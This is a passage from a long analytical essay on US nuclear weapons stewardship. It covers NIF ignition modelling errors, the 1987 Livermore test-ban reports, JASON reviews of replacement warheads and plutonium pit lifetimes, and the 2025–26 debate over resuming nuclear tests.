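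The tent provides a better test. Before NIF opened, some scientists feared that the tent would disturb the implosion, but in 2007 they lacked the computing power to simulate anything so thin. In 2012 Clark and colleagues represented the tent by making the shell slightly thicker where the two touched, and their simulations indicated that it hardly mattered. By 2014 HYDRA could model the tent properly, and the new simulations showed it scarring the capsule during the implosion. Mordy Rosen, a physicist who had worked on fusion at Livermore since 1976, later called the tent "a pernicious killer of implosions". Scientists had therefore thought of this error in advance and could have included it in a list of possible errors, but a crude calculation reassured them that it was small.

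Designers responded by changing the tent so that it gripped the capsule only at the poles. According to S&TR, the laboratory's magazine, the simulations in this case predicted in advance that capsules would perform better, and they did. The magazine gives no figures for the improvement.

### Ignition in 2022

After the campaign, the NNSA gave itself three years to find out whether NIF could ignite a target, according to Physics Today's *US government sets plan for National Ignition Facility* (2012). Livermore switched to implosions that compressed the fuel less but were more stable. Edwards reported in *The Ignition Physics Campaign on NIF* that by 2014 the yield had risen to about 26 kilojoules, and that alpha heating had doubled the yield. This was more energy than the fuel had received, but only 1.4 per cent of what the laser had delivered.

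By May 2016, officials had lost much of their earlier confidence. In a report that month, quoted by the science policy newsletter FYI, the NNSA wrote that the question was "if" NIF could reach ignition in its current configuration, "and not when".

NIF ignited a target in December 2022. Livermore reported that 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, about 120 times the 2014 yield. Livermore has repeated the result several times since, and a shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules.

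Before the December shot, Livermore used HYDRA to forecast a yield more than two and a half times that of the previous attempt, and the result bore this out. But the account comes from the laboratory's own magazine, more than two years later, and it does not give the limits of the predicted range, which matter because a wide range is easy to hit.

Rosen makes the stronger claim that both LASNEX and HYDRA predicted the hohlraum's reheating after ignition "correctly and in detail". A capsule that ignites explodes into the surrounding plasma, which then heats the hohlraum a second time. Because this reheating is a sign of ignition, designers had no clear earlier example to tune the codes to. Outsiders would still need to see the dated predictions to judge how detailed they were.

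The failed forecast also extrapolated much further than the successful one. In 1990 Nova could deliver at most 70 kilojoules of the blue light it used on targets, so designers planning for 1.8 megajoules were extrapolating by a factor of about 25, to conditions no laser had produced. In 2022 designers were predicting the effect of changes to a target they had just fired, after more than a decade of adjusting their models to NIF data. Their success shows that the codes had become good at predicting the effects of changes to a tested design, but it is much weaker evidence that the codes could predict how a completely new design would perform.

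### Still half a nanosecond late

*Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF* (Swadling, Farmer and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Livermore researchers, calls the simulation tools critical to achieving ignition but "not yet truly predictive". They are useful for small changes but unreliable for large ones. The paper deals with the "drive deficit", a problem that remained after NIF achieved ignition. The capsules consistently reach peak fusion 400 to 700 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) later than simulations predict. To get the timing right, modellers reduce the laser power in the simulation by as much as 15 to 20 per cent, although the error in measuring the laser's energy is only about 2 per cent.

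An earlier conference talk by Farmer, Swadling and colleagues, *Modeling Lessons from the Build-A-Hohlraum Campaign*, made the same point more bluntly. Modellers match the data by discarding about a fifth of the laser energy, and they do not expect such models to hold at other scales.

In the experiments behind both accounts, the team looked for the cause of the error by starting with an empty hohlraum and adding windows over the holes, a capsule and a gas filling, one at a time. If one of these had caused the deficit, the gap between measurement and simulation should have widened when the team added it. The gap barely changed, which ruled out several popular explanations. In every version, the hohlraum gave off about 30 per cent less high-energy X-ray radiation than the simulations predicted, and the gold plasma near the wall was hotter than expected. Both findings suggest that the codes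 incorrectly model how this thin, very hot gold emits radiation.

The researchers then reduced that radiation in the simulation by multiplying the gold's opacity, which governs how strongly it absorbs and emits X-rays, by 0.87. For an experiment with a realistic ignition pulse, this cut the simulation's timing error from 300 picoseconds to 100, which is within the measurement uncertainty. Swadling and colleagues describe the multiplier as a blunt instrument. A related set of experiments needed a value of 0.8, and the best value seems to depend on the size of the holes in the hohlraum. George Miller noticed the same symptom in old weapons codes. The multiplier locates the fault more precisely than a general cut in laser power did, but modellers still chose this correction after seeing the data.

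### What does this say about weapons codes?

A sceptic can argue that because success at NIF would have strengthened the case for the weapons codes, failure must weaken it at least a little. The laboratories and their reviewers had tied NIF's purpose to weapons work. The 1990 committee wrote that capsules and nuclear weapons share the same basic physics of heating, implosion and burn, and that their codes have many similarities. The 1997 review expected NIF to test the skills of future weapon stewards. In 2010, NNSA and Livermore officials told GAO that only ignition experiments could settle some important uncertainties about ageing and refurbished weapons. According to GAO, a long delay could eventually reduce the NNSA's confidence in the data it uses to certify the stockpile.

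The institutions are also open to criticism. Livermore wrote the codes, designed the targets and ran the laser, and the standing review committee reported to Livermore's director. The NNSA, which relies on the same laboratory to assess warheads, built a roughly $2 billion campaign around the codes' predictions. The problem went beyond Livermore, because both Academy committees identified the right dangers and still judged that ignition would probably succeed.

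The main defence came from Deeney in 2012, who said that the failure caused no concern for the stockpile because the laboratories can check weapons codes against the many past nuclear tests. Livermore had no comparable record for laser fusion, since nobody had ignited a capsule in a laboratory. A weapon is also far larger than a fusion capsule and uses fission, and the 1997 committee thought that achieving ignition was in many respects harder than making a nuclear weapon work.

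The difference in margins strengthens this defence. If a code overestimates some critical quantity by 10 per cent, a target predicted to exceed its threshold by 5 per cent will fail, but a weapon predicted to exceed its threshold by 40 per cent will still work. NIF's designers had little margin, so errors that weapon designers might never have noticed were enough to prevent ignition.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reasonable person was 90 per cent sure that the weapons codes were sound for the existing stockpile. She gave the campaign a 50 per cent chance of failing if they were, because ignition is so hard, and an 80 per cent chance if they were not, because the same people might have made similar mistakes in both the codes and the campaign. When the campaign failed, her confidence should have dropped to about 85 per cent. That drop is too large to ignore, but too small to justify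 concluding that the warheads would not work.

But the appeal to old tests has a weakness, because the fusion designers had data from nuclear tests too. The Halite/Centurion results helped persuade the 1990 committee, and JASON in 2005 correctly accepted that experiments at the Nevada site had settled whether high energy gain was possible in principle. But those tests could not show how a capsule would behave inside a laser-heated hohlraum, and the 1990 committee had said that even further underground tests would leave this in doubt. Deeney's defence has the same limit when a warhead has new parts or aged materials.

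Defenders can also point out that the system worked, since experiments exposed the error and Livermore's scientists, to their credit, published their own unflattering comparisons. But the reviewers had results from real shots, which neither the laboratory nor the NNSA could dismiss, and modellers, unlike weapon designers, could run more full-scale experiments whenever they had a new explanation to test. Even so, the modellers took about two years after the campaign to account for most of the missing yield from one shot, and they are still working on the drive deficit.

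## The test-ban debate: can calculation replace testing?

Deeney's defence of the weapons codes depended on nuclear tests, which the United States had stopped twenty years earlier. Well before the moratorium, weapon scientists had disagreed about whether it was safe to stop. In 1987, scientists at Livermore examined the same history of faulty warheads, much of it secret, and sent Congress opposite answers.

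### Two reports from one laboratory

The United States and the Soviet Union already kept their underground tests below 150 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) Some outside analysts wanted a much lower limit. *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel, 1987) proposed unlimited tests below 1 kiloton at one special site, plus an average of one test a year of up to 15 kilotons to check the stockpile. The Reagan administration objected that a complete ban would prevent it from checking that existing warheads were reliable.

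On 30 March 1987, six members of Congress wrote to Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, asking him to let Ray Kidder review what the government had told Congress about past faults in the stockpile. They wanted to know whether those faults showed a need for nuclear tests, or whether it would be enough to rely on inspection, non-nuclear tests and "remanufacture" (building new copies of a proven warhead to the original specifications).

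Batzel agreed, although he called it unusual for Congress to ask for a particular employee. He warned that Kidder had no recent experience designing weapons and had never been responsible for judging their reliability. He also asked George Miller, who then ran Livermore's weapons work, to write a separate analysis. Both reports are dated October 1987.

### The case for testing

Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) wrote in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* that a third of the weapon designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve a problem. Nuclear tests had also revealed the problem in three-quarters of these cases. So about a quarter of all the designs had a fault that might have gone unnoticed under a test ban, even though the designers had thought each of these weapons reliable when it entered service.

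Their best example was the W80, the cruise missile warhead. Shortly before it was due to enter service, the laboratory tested one at the lowest temperature at which it had to work. The first stage produced only a small fraction of the expected yield, too little to set off the second. Earlier nuclear tests had succeeded, and neither computer models nor non-nuclear tests at the same low temperature had revealed a problem. Designers changed the warhead and a second cold test succeeded, but Miller and colleagues admitted that they still could not simulate the first failure from basic physics.

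They also doubted that anyone could make a true copy of an old warhead. The W68, a submarine missile warhead, and the W84, a cruise missile warhead, had both produced lower yields than their designers predicted from the production specifications. Nobody had been able to explain why, so the specifications must have left out something important.

Rocket engineers had run into the same problem. In 1982 the US Navy hired Lockheed to rebuild the motors of Britain's Polaris missiles as exactly as possible, about fourteen years after production had ended. The original supplier of an insulating material could no longer provide it. A substitute met the written specification but wore away much faster when engineers fired a complete motor, so they had to make the insulation thicker. Without that test, they might have installed the thinner insulation in every missile.

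Miller and colleagues had three objections to relying on computers: the codes only approximated the physics, they could not include every process in detail, and data to check them were scarce. Because each stage of an explosion affects the next, an early error grows as the calculation proceeds. Livermore had eight large computers for this work at the time, and El Capitan is more than a billion times as fast as any of them. The added speed addresses the first two objections but not the scarcity of data.

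Finally, Miller and colleagues argued that without nuclear tests, designers' judgment could fade in as little as three to five years. They conceded that designers had fixed most stockpile problems without a test, but those designers had learned their judgment from tests. They cited the earlier moratorium from 1958 to 1961, during which seven new designs entered the stockpile. Afterwards, the laboratories found that four of the 24 designs then in service had problems that only more tests could resolve.

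### Kidder's answer

In the abstract of *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder (1987) concluded that the history of the 14 troubled designs had "little if any relevance" to the weapons in service in 1987, though he did not dispute that the faults had occurred. He found those weapons robust enough to give confidence in remanufactured copies without a nuclear test. He also wanted the Energy Department to start preparing for a test ban, partly by ensuring that factories could still get the materials they needed.

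The two sides therefore disagreed about what the 14 cases showed. Miller and colleagues combined problems caused by ageing, safety concerns, extreme conditions and mistaken physics. That total suggests how often a newly deployed weapon turns out to have a fault, but it is a poor guide to how often a proven weapon fails because it has aged. A country that stops introducing new designs mainly needs to know the rate of failures from ageing.

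The W80's history supports both sides. Its cold-weather fault was present from the beginning, so a country that tested its weapons properly before deployment and then did not change them would not face it again. But the fault also shows that designers could badly misjudge the effect of a small change in conditions, even with good codes, relevant nuclear tests and a non-nuclear experiment to guide them. Miller and colleagues replied to critics that no weapon could ever be "thoroughly tested", because the laboratories usually conducted fewer than ten nuclear tests of each design over a service life of twenty years.

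Kidder's claim was about keeping existing weapons as they were, and he accepted that some changes required testing. *Reports by Ray Kidder*, a list on the Federation of American Scientists' website, includes two 1991 studies in which he estimated how many tests the laboratories would need to add newer safety features.

### What access made possible

Without Kidder, Congress would have had to accept or reject the laboratory's interpretation of the 14 cases without knowing the details. Kidder could examine each case and say which ones mattered. The public learned much less, because his unclassified report is an abridged version of a secret study, with the deletions marked. But readers could see that the dispute was over whether the cases were relevant, not whether they had happened, so they knew what to ask the next expert with a clearance.

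Batzel's criticism of Kidder's experience was fair, but if only people responsible for the stockpile are qualified to judge it, no qualified judge is independent. Miller and colleagues relied partly on another review, by an advisory committee that had spent many days with designers at both laboratories and supported their main technical points. The committee advised the University of California, which ran both laboratories, and one of its members, Herbert York, had been Livermore's first director.

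Kidder's access also depended on official permission. In 1998, after he retired, the government's arms control agency asked him to review questions about remanufacture. He still had a clearance, but the Energy Department refused to show him the secret material he needed, which the need-to-know rule allowed it to do without having to answer his criticisms.

### JASON's reading of the record

By 1995 the United States had stopped testing and was negotiating a worldwide ban, and officials had to decide whether to seek an exception for small nuclear explosions. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), another group with full access, examined the old faults in *Nuclear Testing*, a JASON study. They reviewed the test history and margins of every weapon type due to stay in service, drawing on more than 1,000 tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous twenty years.

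The JASON panel largely agreed with Kidder on the main point of the 1987 dispute. It found that past problems requiring nuclear tests were "primarily the result of incomplete or inadequate design activities", and that designers had since corrected them. All the weapon types had adequate margins, and the laboratories could increase those margins in straightforward ways during routine maintenance. The panel considered increasing the margins more valuable than continuing small tests.

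The panel also judged what the United States could learn from tests of different sizes:

| Size of test | What Drell and colleagues thought it would offer |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 pounds of TNT | At best, confirmation of a safety property that nobody needed to confirm again |
| Up to 100 tons | A partial and possibly misleading indication of performance |
| Up to 500 tons | Some confidence in a remanufactured first stage, but only if such tests continued indefinitely |
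| More than about 10,000 tons | Possible proof that the laboratories had fixed a very serious fault |

The small tests that a treaty might have allowed therefore could not have settled the most serious doubts. The panel thought that if a weapon type developed a grave problem, the country might need a large test and should be ready to leave the treaty to carry it out.

In reaching these conclusions, the panel assumed that the United States would not develop new designs. It also warned that designers would need great self-discipline to avoid "improvements" that made a weapon less reliable, and that replacement parts made by new methods could eventually reduce confidence. Some of Miller's case therefore still stands, because his unexplained W68 and W84 results concerned what happens when a factory builds a weapon again.

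In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, a review for a Californian campaign group of an earlier JASON study, Mello (1995) argued that JASON was not independent because its chairman, Sidney Drell, and many other members had close ties to the Energy Department. The same objection applies to the testing study, which Drell also led and which endorsed the department's costly new stewardship programme. But the panel also included three experienced weapon designers, Seymour Sack, John Richter and John Kammerdiener, who had reason to defend testing and still signed a report concluding that the country could manage without it.

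### Clinton's terms and the Senate's vote

JASON dated its conclusions 3 August 1995, and eight days later President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. His conditions were that the United States would fund stewardship, keep its laboratories modern, remain able to resume testing, and improve both its monitoring of foreign tests and its intelligence on other countries' weapons. He was also prepared to leave the treaty if a critical weapon failed certification. President Kennedy had made similar promises in 1963, when he agreed to test only underground.

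Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but ratification required a two-thirds majority in the Senate. *Senate Hearing 105-267* contains letters from September 1997 in which the laboratory directors Bruce Tarter of Livermore and Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos answered questions from Jon Kyl, a Republican opponent of the treaty. It also reprints the 1987 report by Miller and colleagues, so senators were considering an argument that predated both the moratorium and the stewardship programme.

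In October 1999, the three directors testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Tarter thought a well-funded stewardship programme had an excellent chance of success, but he would not guarantee it. Paul Robinson of Sandia was more worried. He considered testing the surest way to validate a weapon, and warned that the United States would suffer if it conducted no nuclear explosions at all while other countries conducted ones too small to detect. Both sides of the debate could quote the directors' testimony, because it gave the programme a good chance of success but no guarantee.

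Opponents' best technical argument was that the United States would give up a proven method indefinitely before the laboratories had finished the computers and experimental machines meant to replace it. Nobody could yet say whether these would be good enough. Opponents also argued that the United States would obey the treaty while other states secretly tested and improved their weapons.

Supporters replied that the United States had already stopped testing, so the treaty would mainly restrict other countries. The United States had carried out more tests than any other country and would keep that advantage if every country stopped. The treaty would also add monitoring stations and, once in force, a right to request on-site inspections. If stewardship failed, the president could withdraw from the treaty.

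On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. The vote did not settle whether calculation could replace testing, and the laboratories still had to certify the warheads each year without being able to test them. The government gave up the prospect of treaty inspections and got no new measurements of how its weapons performed.

### What the Academies found in 2002 and 2012

After the vote, Clinton asked General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to look for a way forward. Shalikashvili wanted the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical issues, and its committee, chaired by the physicist John Holdren, reported in 2002. The committee judged that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons under the treaty if it supplied enough money and skilled people. It also pointed out that, even when testing was legal,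 the weapons programme had never seen a need to regularly explode warheads from the stockpile. Engineers looked for ageing mainly by taking weapons apart.

This seems to contradict Miller's claim that testing had revealed three-quarters of the serious problems. Both can be true if the tests mostly exposed faults in fairly new designs, while inspections found most of the effects of aging. JASON's finding about inadequate design work supports this explanation.

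A second Academies committee, led by the physicist Ellen Williams, reported in 2012 that the laboratories were better able to maintain the stockpile without testing than the 2002 committee had expected. Much of the case in 2002 had depended on plans, but by 2012 the laboratories had ten more years of surveillance, faster computers, experience of refurbishing warheads, and new evidence that plutonium aged more slowly than some had feared. The international network of monitoring stations had also gone from partial to mostly complete. Like the 2002 committee, the 2012 committee made its verdict conditional on steady funding and a capable workforce.

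The 1995, 2002 and 2012 studies are not fully independent. Richard Garwin took part in all of them, and Tarter, who had certified the stockpile as Livermore's director, served on the 2012 committee. The members also relied on much the same archive and on briefings from the same laboratories. Still, several groups with clearances, including people who had designed weapons, could not find a present need to test. But none of these groups saw a weapon explode after 1992, so although the later studies could report better tools and fuller records, they could not check their conclusions against a new test.

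Miller's opinion changed too. In 1987 he and his colleagues wrote that computers "may never" replace nuclear tests. His 2025 paper on stewardship accepts calculation as a sound basis for confidence as long as designs stay close to the test record. The tools improved enormously in between, which is a good reason for him to change his mind. But he had also spent years leading a laboratory whose budget depended on stewardship, just as its work in 1987 had depended on testing.

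### Testing "on an equal basis"

President Trump's order of October 2025 revived the dispute with a different argument. According to the Russian newspaper MK's *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026), he said he did not want the United States to be the only country that did not test. He said that Russia and China were testing without talking about it, and also named North Korea and Pakistan. None of this implies that an American warhead has a fault. Lewis and Stein pointed out that Trump gave the order to the Department of War, although the Energy Department tests nuclear weapons.

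Chris Wright, the energy secretary, testified in May 2026 that there was no technical need to resume nuclear explosions. State Department officials argued for testing on an "equal basis" with countries they believed were carrying out secret tests. The two positions are compatible, because Wright was talking about whether American weapons work and the officials were talking about how to respond to rivals. People go wrong when they use one claim to support the other, for instance by treating a suspected Chinese test as a reason to doubt an American warhead.

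By early October 2026, the administration had announced no nuclear explosion and was working instead on finding out what others were doing. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the September blast in Nevada mimicked a "decoupled" test, a kind that China is alleged to conduct in secret. In such a test, a country sets off the device in a large underground cavity, which weakens the tremor. According to MK, the NNSA used radioactive tracers in the Nevada experiment and recorded the effects with seismometers, infrasound detectors and other instruments.

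Diplomacy might offer a more direct way to answer the same question. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, report that the administration is pushing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. Visitors with instruments could detect things that distant seismometers miss. JASON noted in 1995 that on-site monitors could measure the neutrons from a very small test without revealing bomb design secrets.

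### Which of these claims can a simulation answer?

Calculation is most useful for supporting the claim that an existing warhead still works when it has changed little since its nuclear tests. It gives weaker support for a warhead with many new parts, and the W80 shows that even a seemingly small change from tested conditions can mislead designers.

A simulation cannot show whether weapon scientists still have the judgment to use it well. Miller and colleagues predicted in 1987 that this judgment would soon start to fade without nuclear tests. The laboratories have now gone 34 years without one, and their directors still express confidence in the stockpile. Their confidence is some evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts, since they could have asked for a test and have not. But people whose judgment has weakened may not notice, and there are no recent nuclear test results that could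 reveal their mistakes.

Allies and rivals cannot inspect the codes, so a better simulation affects their confidence in the weapons only if they trust the people who describe it. A rival considering an attack could also be deterred without believing that every warhead would work. If he thought that seven in ten would explode instead of nine in ten, he would still face a catastrophe. A nuclear test might impress him more than a calculation because it is far more visible, but a single success would reveal little about weapons of other types.

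American weapons codes also cannot show whether China or Russia is testing. Analysts use other computer models to calculate what signal a hidden explosion would produce, and the Nevada experiment gave them data to check those models. But the evidence still has to come from foreign test sites.

The value of testing in response is partly a technical question, which the older studies help answer. The 2002 committee thought that a country could not count on hiding an explosion larger than 1 or 2 kilotons. If the United States answered secret tests of a few hundred tons or less with tests of the same size, it would be in the range where JASON had expected only modest benefits for the American stockpile, and it might have to keep testing indefinitely to get even those. Other countries could gain more. The experts in Losey (2025, *Experts*) agreed that if the United States resumed full nuclear tests,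 others would follow and have a chance to catch up. China has announced only 45 nuclear tests, while the United States has records of more than a thousand, so each new test would add proportionately far more to China's records.

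## New warheads and ageing plutonium: laboratories judging their own products

Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of American warheads, certify them, inspect them every year, report their faults, and receive the money to repair or replace them. They might therefore hide a fault to protect their reputation as designers, or exaggerate one to win work.

The laboratories have incentives both to understate present problems and to emphasise future ones. Scientists who report a serious flaw may embarrass the colleagues who designed the warhead, and a director who could no longer certify it without a nuclear test would be admitting that stewardship had failed at its main task. But a director who declared the stockpile sound for the next hundred years would find it harder to ask for new machines, factories and designers. The most convenient message for a laboratory is therefore that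 the warheads work now but may fail later unless the government pays for more work. That may well be true, since materials age, but it is very hard to check because no measurement made today can directly contradict it.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In the mid-2000s, the NNSA used this kind of argument to propose new warheads. Congress had first funded the programme, called the Reliable Replacement Warhead, for fiscal 2005. Lawmakers described it only as a way to make existing weapons more reliable, longer-lasting and easier to certify (Congressional Research Service, 2007). It started with $9 million, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons* (2007). For fiscal 2008, the Bush administration asked for almost $89 million for the Energy Department's work on it and another $30 million for the Navy's.

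The NNSA argued that every replaced part takes an old warhead further from the design that the laboratories tested, so certification becomes steadily harder. It said a new design could have the same military role but be easier to build, contain fewer hazardous materials and be harder for a thief to use. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2009) describes critics' reply that refurbishment could maintain the old warheads indefinitely, and that deploying untested ones might make a return to testing more likely. The NNSA's argument also counted against its own proposal, because a new design has no test record and only resembles older devices that were tested.

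Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design the new warhead. Physics Today's *Academies urge new weapons designs* (2015) reports that Dimitri Kusnezov of the NNSA recalled the "fierceness" with which they tried to outdo each other. On 2 March 2007 the NNSA chose Livermore's design, the more cautious of the two, according to the American Physical Society. The rivalry gave each laboratory a strong motive to find weaknesses in the other's design, but neither had a motive to argue that the country did not need a new warhead.

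Congress had asked for JASON's opinion in 2006. In its unclassified summary, dated 29 August 2007, the panel wrote that "certification is not yet assured", the Arms Control Association reported. According to passages quoted in Lewis (2007), *JASON Questions RRW*, JASON wanted better ways to measure how closely the new design was connected to the old test data, and more non-nuclear experiments than the laboratories had planned. It also wanted codes that could predict when a device would fail and when the codes themselves would stop being reliable, and a better understanding of how the new warhead's materials would age.

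A month later, NNSA announced the review in a press release titled *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW* (2007). According to the release, JASON had concluded that the current approach could lead to certification without a test, given "additional technical, experimental and peer review enhancements". Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control analyst, criticised this condition, remarking that with enough enhancements the Hindenburg would have been fine too. The release was not strictly false, since JASON had not ruled out certification, but it omitted JASON's view that the certification plan needed more development. Outsiders could spot the omission because JASON had written its own public summary.

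Congress removed the programme's money for fiscal 2008. The next year it again provided none, refusing even $10 million to develop the design further and document past work, as Lewis describes in *After the Reliable Replacement Warhead*. JASON's doubts were one reason, but opponents also thought the warhead unnecessary and harmful to efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. Lawmakers took the technical criticism seriously enough to order the NNSA to start a new research programme on certification, writing that JASON had revealed "significant systemic gaps" in the existing process, according to the National Academies.

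### How long does a plutonium core last?

Ageing plutonium was one of the main reasons to doubt the old warheads. The first stage of a weapon contains a plutonium core called a pit. The plutonium's radioactive decay damages the metal and leaves helium and other elements in it. The United States lost its ability to make pits in quantity when Rocky Flats closed, so it needed to know how long the existing ones would last.

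Nobody knew, because designers had never expected the weapons to grow old. Martz, who started a programme at Los Alamos in 1997 to study ageing in all of a weapon's materials, recalls that its $7 million budget grew fivefold within a few years. By 1999, Los Alamos had 40 such projects and other sites had about 100. Worry about ageing had also become a source of income for the laboratories, although they could hardly have answered the question without this research.

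According to Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigns against weapons work at Livermore, the Energy Department's early estimate of pit lifetime was 45 years, and the NNSA relied largely on that estimate to argue for a new pit factory. Another campaign group, Nuclear Watch New Mexico, says it asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to require an independent review. He added the requirement to the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2004, and JASON was assigned the review.

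The two design laboratories spent five years on their own classified studies, and in November 2006 the NNSA announced their conclusion that most pits in most types of weapon would last at least 85 years. JASON reviewed the work as the laboratories were finishing it. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public version of JASON's report, gives a minimum lifetime of more than 100 years for most types. The laboratories had proposed or begun remedies for the remaining types. The public report does not give a lifetime for each type of warhead.

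The laboratories had used three kinds of evidence. They re-examined old nuclear tests of devices with pits of various ages. They measured old plutonium, and also new plutonium mixed with a faster-decaying form to speed up the damage. They also simulated how weapons would perform as the metal's properties changed. None of the tested pits can have been more than about fifty years old, because plutonium production began in the 1940s and testing stopped in 1992. The figure of 100 years was therefore an extrapolation, and Hemley and colleagues asked for samples with the equivalent of a century or more of damage, so that scientists could interpolate instead. They also noted that researchers had measured the metal's strength only under slow loading, which may be of little use for predicting how it behaves in an implosion.

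A pit's lifetime also depends on the warhead around it. Hemley and colleagues define the end of life as the moment when the weapon's margin M has shrunk to the size of the uncertainty U. If ageing removes a steady and well-known amount S from the margin each year, then

lifetime = (M − U) / S

With invented figures of 30 for M, 10 for U and 0.1 a year for S, the pit lasts 200 years. In a warhead with a margin of only 12, the same pit lasts 20 years. If a second analyst puts U at 11, the first lifetime falls to 190 years and the second to 10. So for a warhead with little margin, the estimated lifetime may depend more on how the analyst treats errors than on the plutonium. Designers can also extend a pit's life by increasing the margin elsewhere in the weapon.

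The 85-year estimate is more believable because it weakened the case for a factory that the laboratories' sponsor wanted. But it also reflected well on the laboratories' products, so their motives were mixed. JASON had less at stake, but it relied on briefings and data from the same laboratories.

### From 100 years to "aging slowly"

In 2018 a Senate committee told the NNSA to commission another JASON assessment. The agency considered the task too large for one summer and agreed with JASON and the committee's staff to start with a short letter. The NNSA sent the letter to Congress with replies from the laboratories (NNSA, 2020).

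In the letter, dated 23 November 2019, JASON reported that experiments over the previous decade had found age-related changes in plutonium. It saw no sign of an approaching problem, but warned that the codes might not be valid for aged pits. It also found that the laboratories had not given the research enough priority. JASON urged the government to restore pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible", because some pits in the stockpile would reach 80 years old even if production went well. JASON's detailed findings are in a secret appendix.

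The letter neither repeated nor withdrew the figure of 100 years. Liang (2026) notes in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that the letter became part of the justification for producing 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant in South Carolina. It cannot have been the original reason, because the NNSA had already adopted that plan in 2018.

JASON completed the full study in March 2026. In July the government provided a copy of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) that contained a title page and two blank pages. It had removed the whole text of a summary marked "unclassified", citing a legal exemption that protects internal deliberations. On 7 August the NNSA released the summary with its text restored, but not the full report. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) called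 the release a win for transparency.

The missing text revealed little that an adversary could use. JASON wrote that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the observed changes do not call present performance into question. It expected the laboratories to have updated assessments for each type of weapon by fiscal 2030. It also wanted the country to be able to make pits in case later problems required them.

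Campaigners argue that this undermines the case for hurrying. The NNSA's working estimate is that the South Carolina plant will cost $25 billion, and it expects completion between late 2031 and mid-2035. JASON's findings weaken the claim that ageing makes the plant urgent, but they do not show that it is unnecessary. New plants take many years to build, and new warheads might need new pits whatever the condition of the old ones. The summary gives no lifetime in years, so the public cannot tell whether JASON still stands by its 2006 estimate. Publishing a single updated minimum lifetime for most pit types, as JASON did in 2006, would help voters judge the spending.

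### JASON and the laboratory directors, 2009

At the request of a House subcommittee, JASON had also reviewed the broader claim that refurbished warheads would become harder to certify. The panel had access to secret design information. Its public summary, *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009), reported no evidence that accumulated changes had increased the risk to certification and concluded that methods like those already in use could extend warhead lifetimes for decades "with no anticipated loss in confidence".

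According to the summary, the government had changed the military requirements for some warheads to keep them certified. JASON attributed the changes to a better understanding of how the weapons had performed from the beginning, not to ageing. With refurbishment, the warheads could again meet all but one of the main original requirements. An outsider who hears that a warhead is still certified therefore also needs to know whether its requirements have changed.

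Kristensen and Oelrich, of the Federation of American Scientists, called the study an "unambiguous rejection" of the case for replacement warheads. But Michael Turner, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, told Arms Control Today, in *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*, that the study gave him no confidence in the country's ability to sustain the stockpile under a test ban. He had some grounds for concern, since JASON thought that the inspection programme was becoming inadequate and that unstable funding threatened the laboratories' expertise.

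Turner then asked the three laboratory directors for their views. Lugo (2010), in *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary*, quotes their letters. Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos generally agreed with the findings but thought people had misinterpreted some of them. George Miller of Livermore wrote that the findings understated "the challenges and risks" without the fuller discussion in the classified report. All three endorsed JASON's warnings about inspection and instability, which implied a need for more money.

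The Los Alamos Study Group, in *Labs Strike Back at Efforts to Halt Nuclear Warhead Innovation* (2010), accused the directors of lobbying for their own funding. The Arms Control Association, in *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report*, more usefully observed that none of them had contradicted JASON's main finding. After the Obama administration requested a budget increase of nearly 10 per cent and kept replacement available as an option, the directors said that the administration's approach carried an acceptable level of risk. An outsider could not tell from this whether they had simply wanted money or had sincerely believed that they needed more money and more options.

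Miller's objection is hard to answer because it relied on pages most readers could not see. The JASON panel had written both the secret report and the summary, so it was well placed to know whether the summary misrepresented the report. A short public reply from the panel, confirming or correcting the summary, could have resolved much of the dispute without revealing any secrets.

### Who pays JASON?

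The NNSA pays for many JASON reviews of its own work and writes the questions, often after Congress has ordered a study. For the pit review, it asked six questions about whether the laboratories' research was sound and where it needed more work, but none about whether the country needed a pit factory. In the definitions it supplied for the 2009 study, the agency described replacement as offering easier manufacture, larger margins, better safety and perhaps a smaller stockpile, but mentioned no advantages of refurbishment.

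JASON nevertheless reached conclusions in 2007 and 2009 that the NNSA did not welcome. Most of its members don't depend on the NNSA for their careers, although many have advised the weapons programme for decades. Sidney Drell and Roy Schwitters, for instance, took part in both the 2005 review of QMU and the pit review. The 2007 and 2009 conclusions are good evidence that JASON doesn't simply write what its sponsor wants, but weaker evidence that it would notice an assumption it shares with the laboratories.

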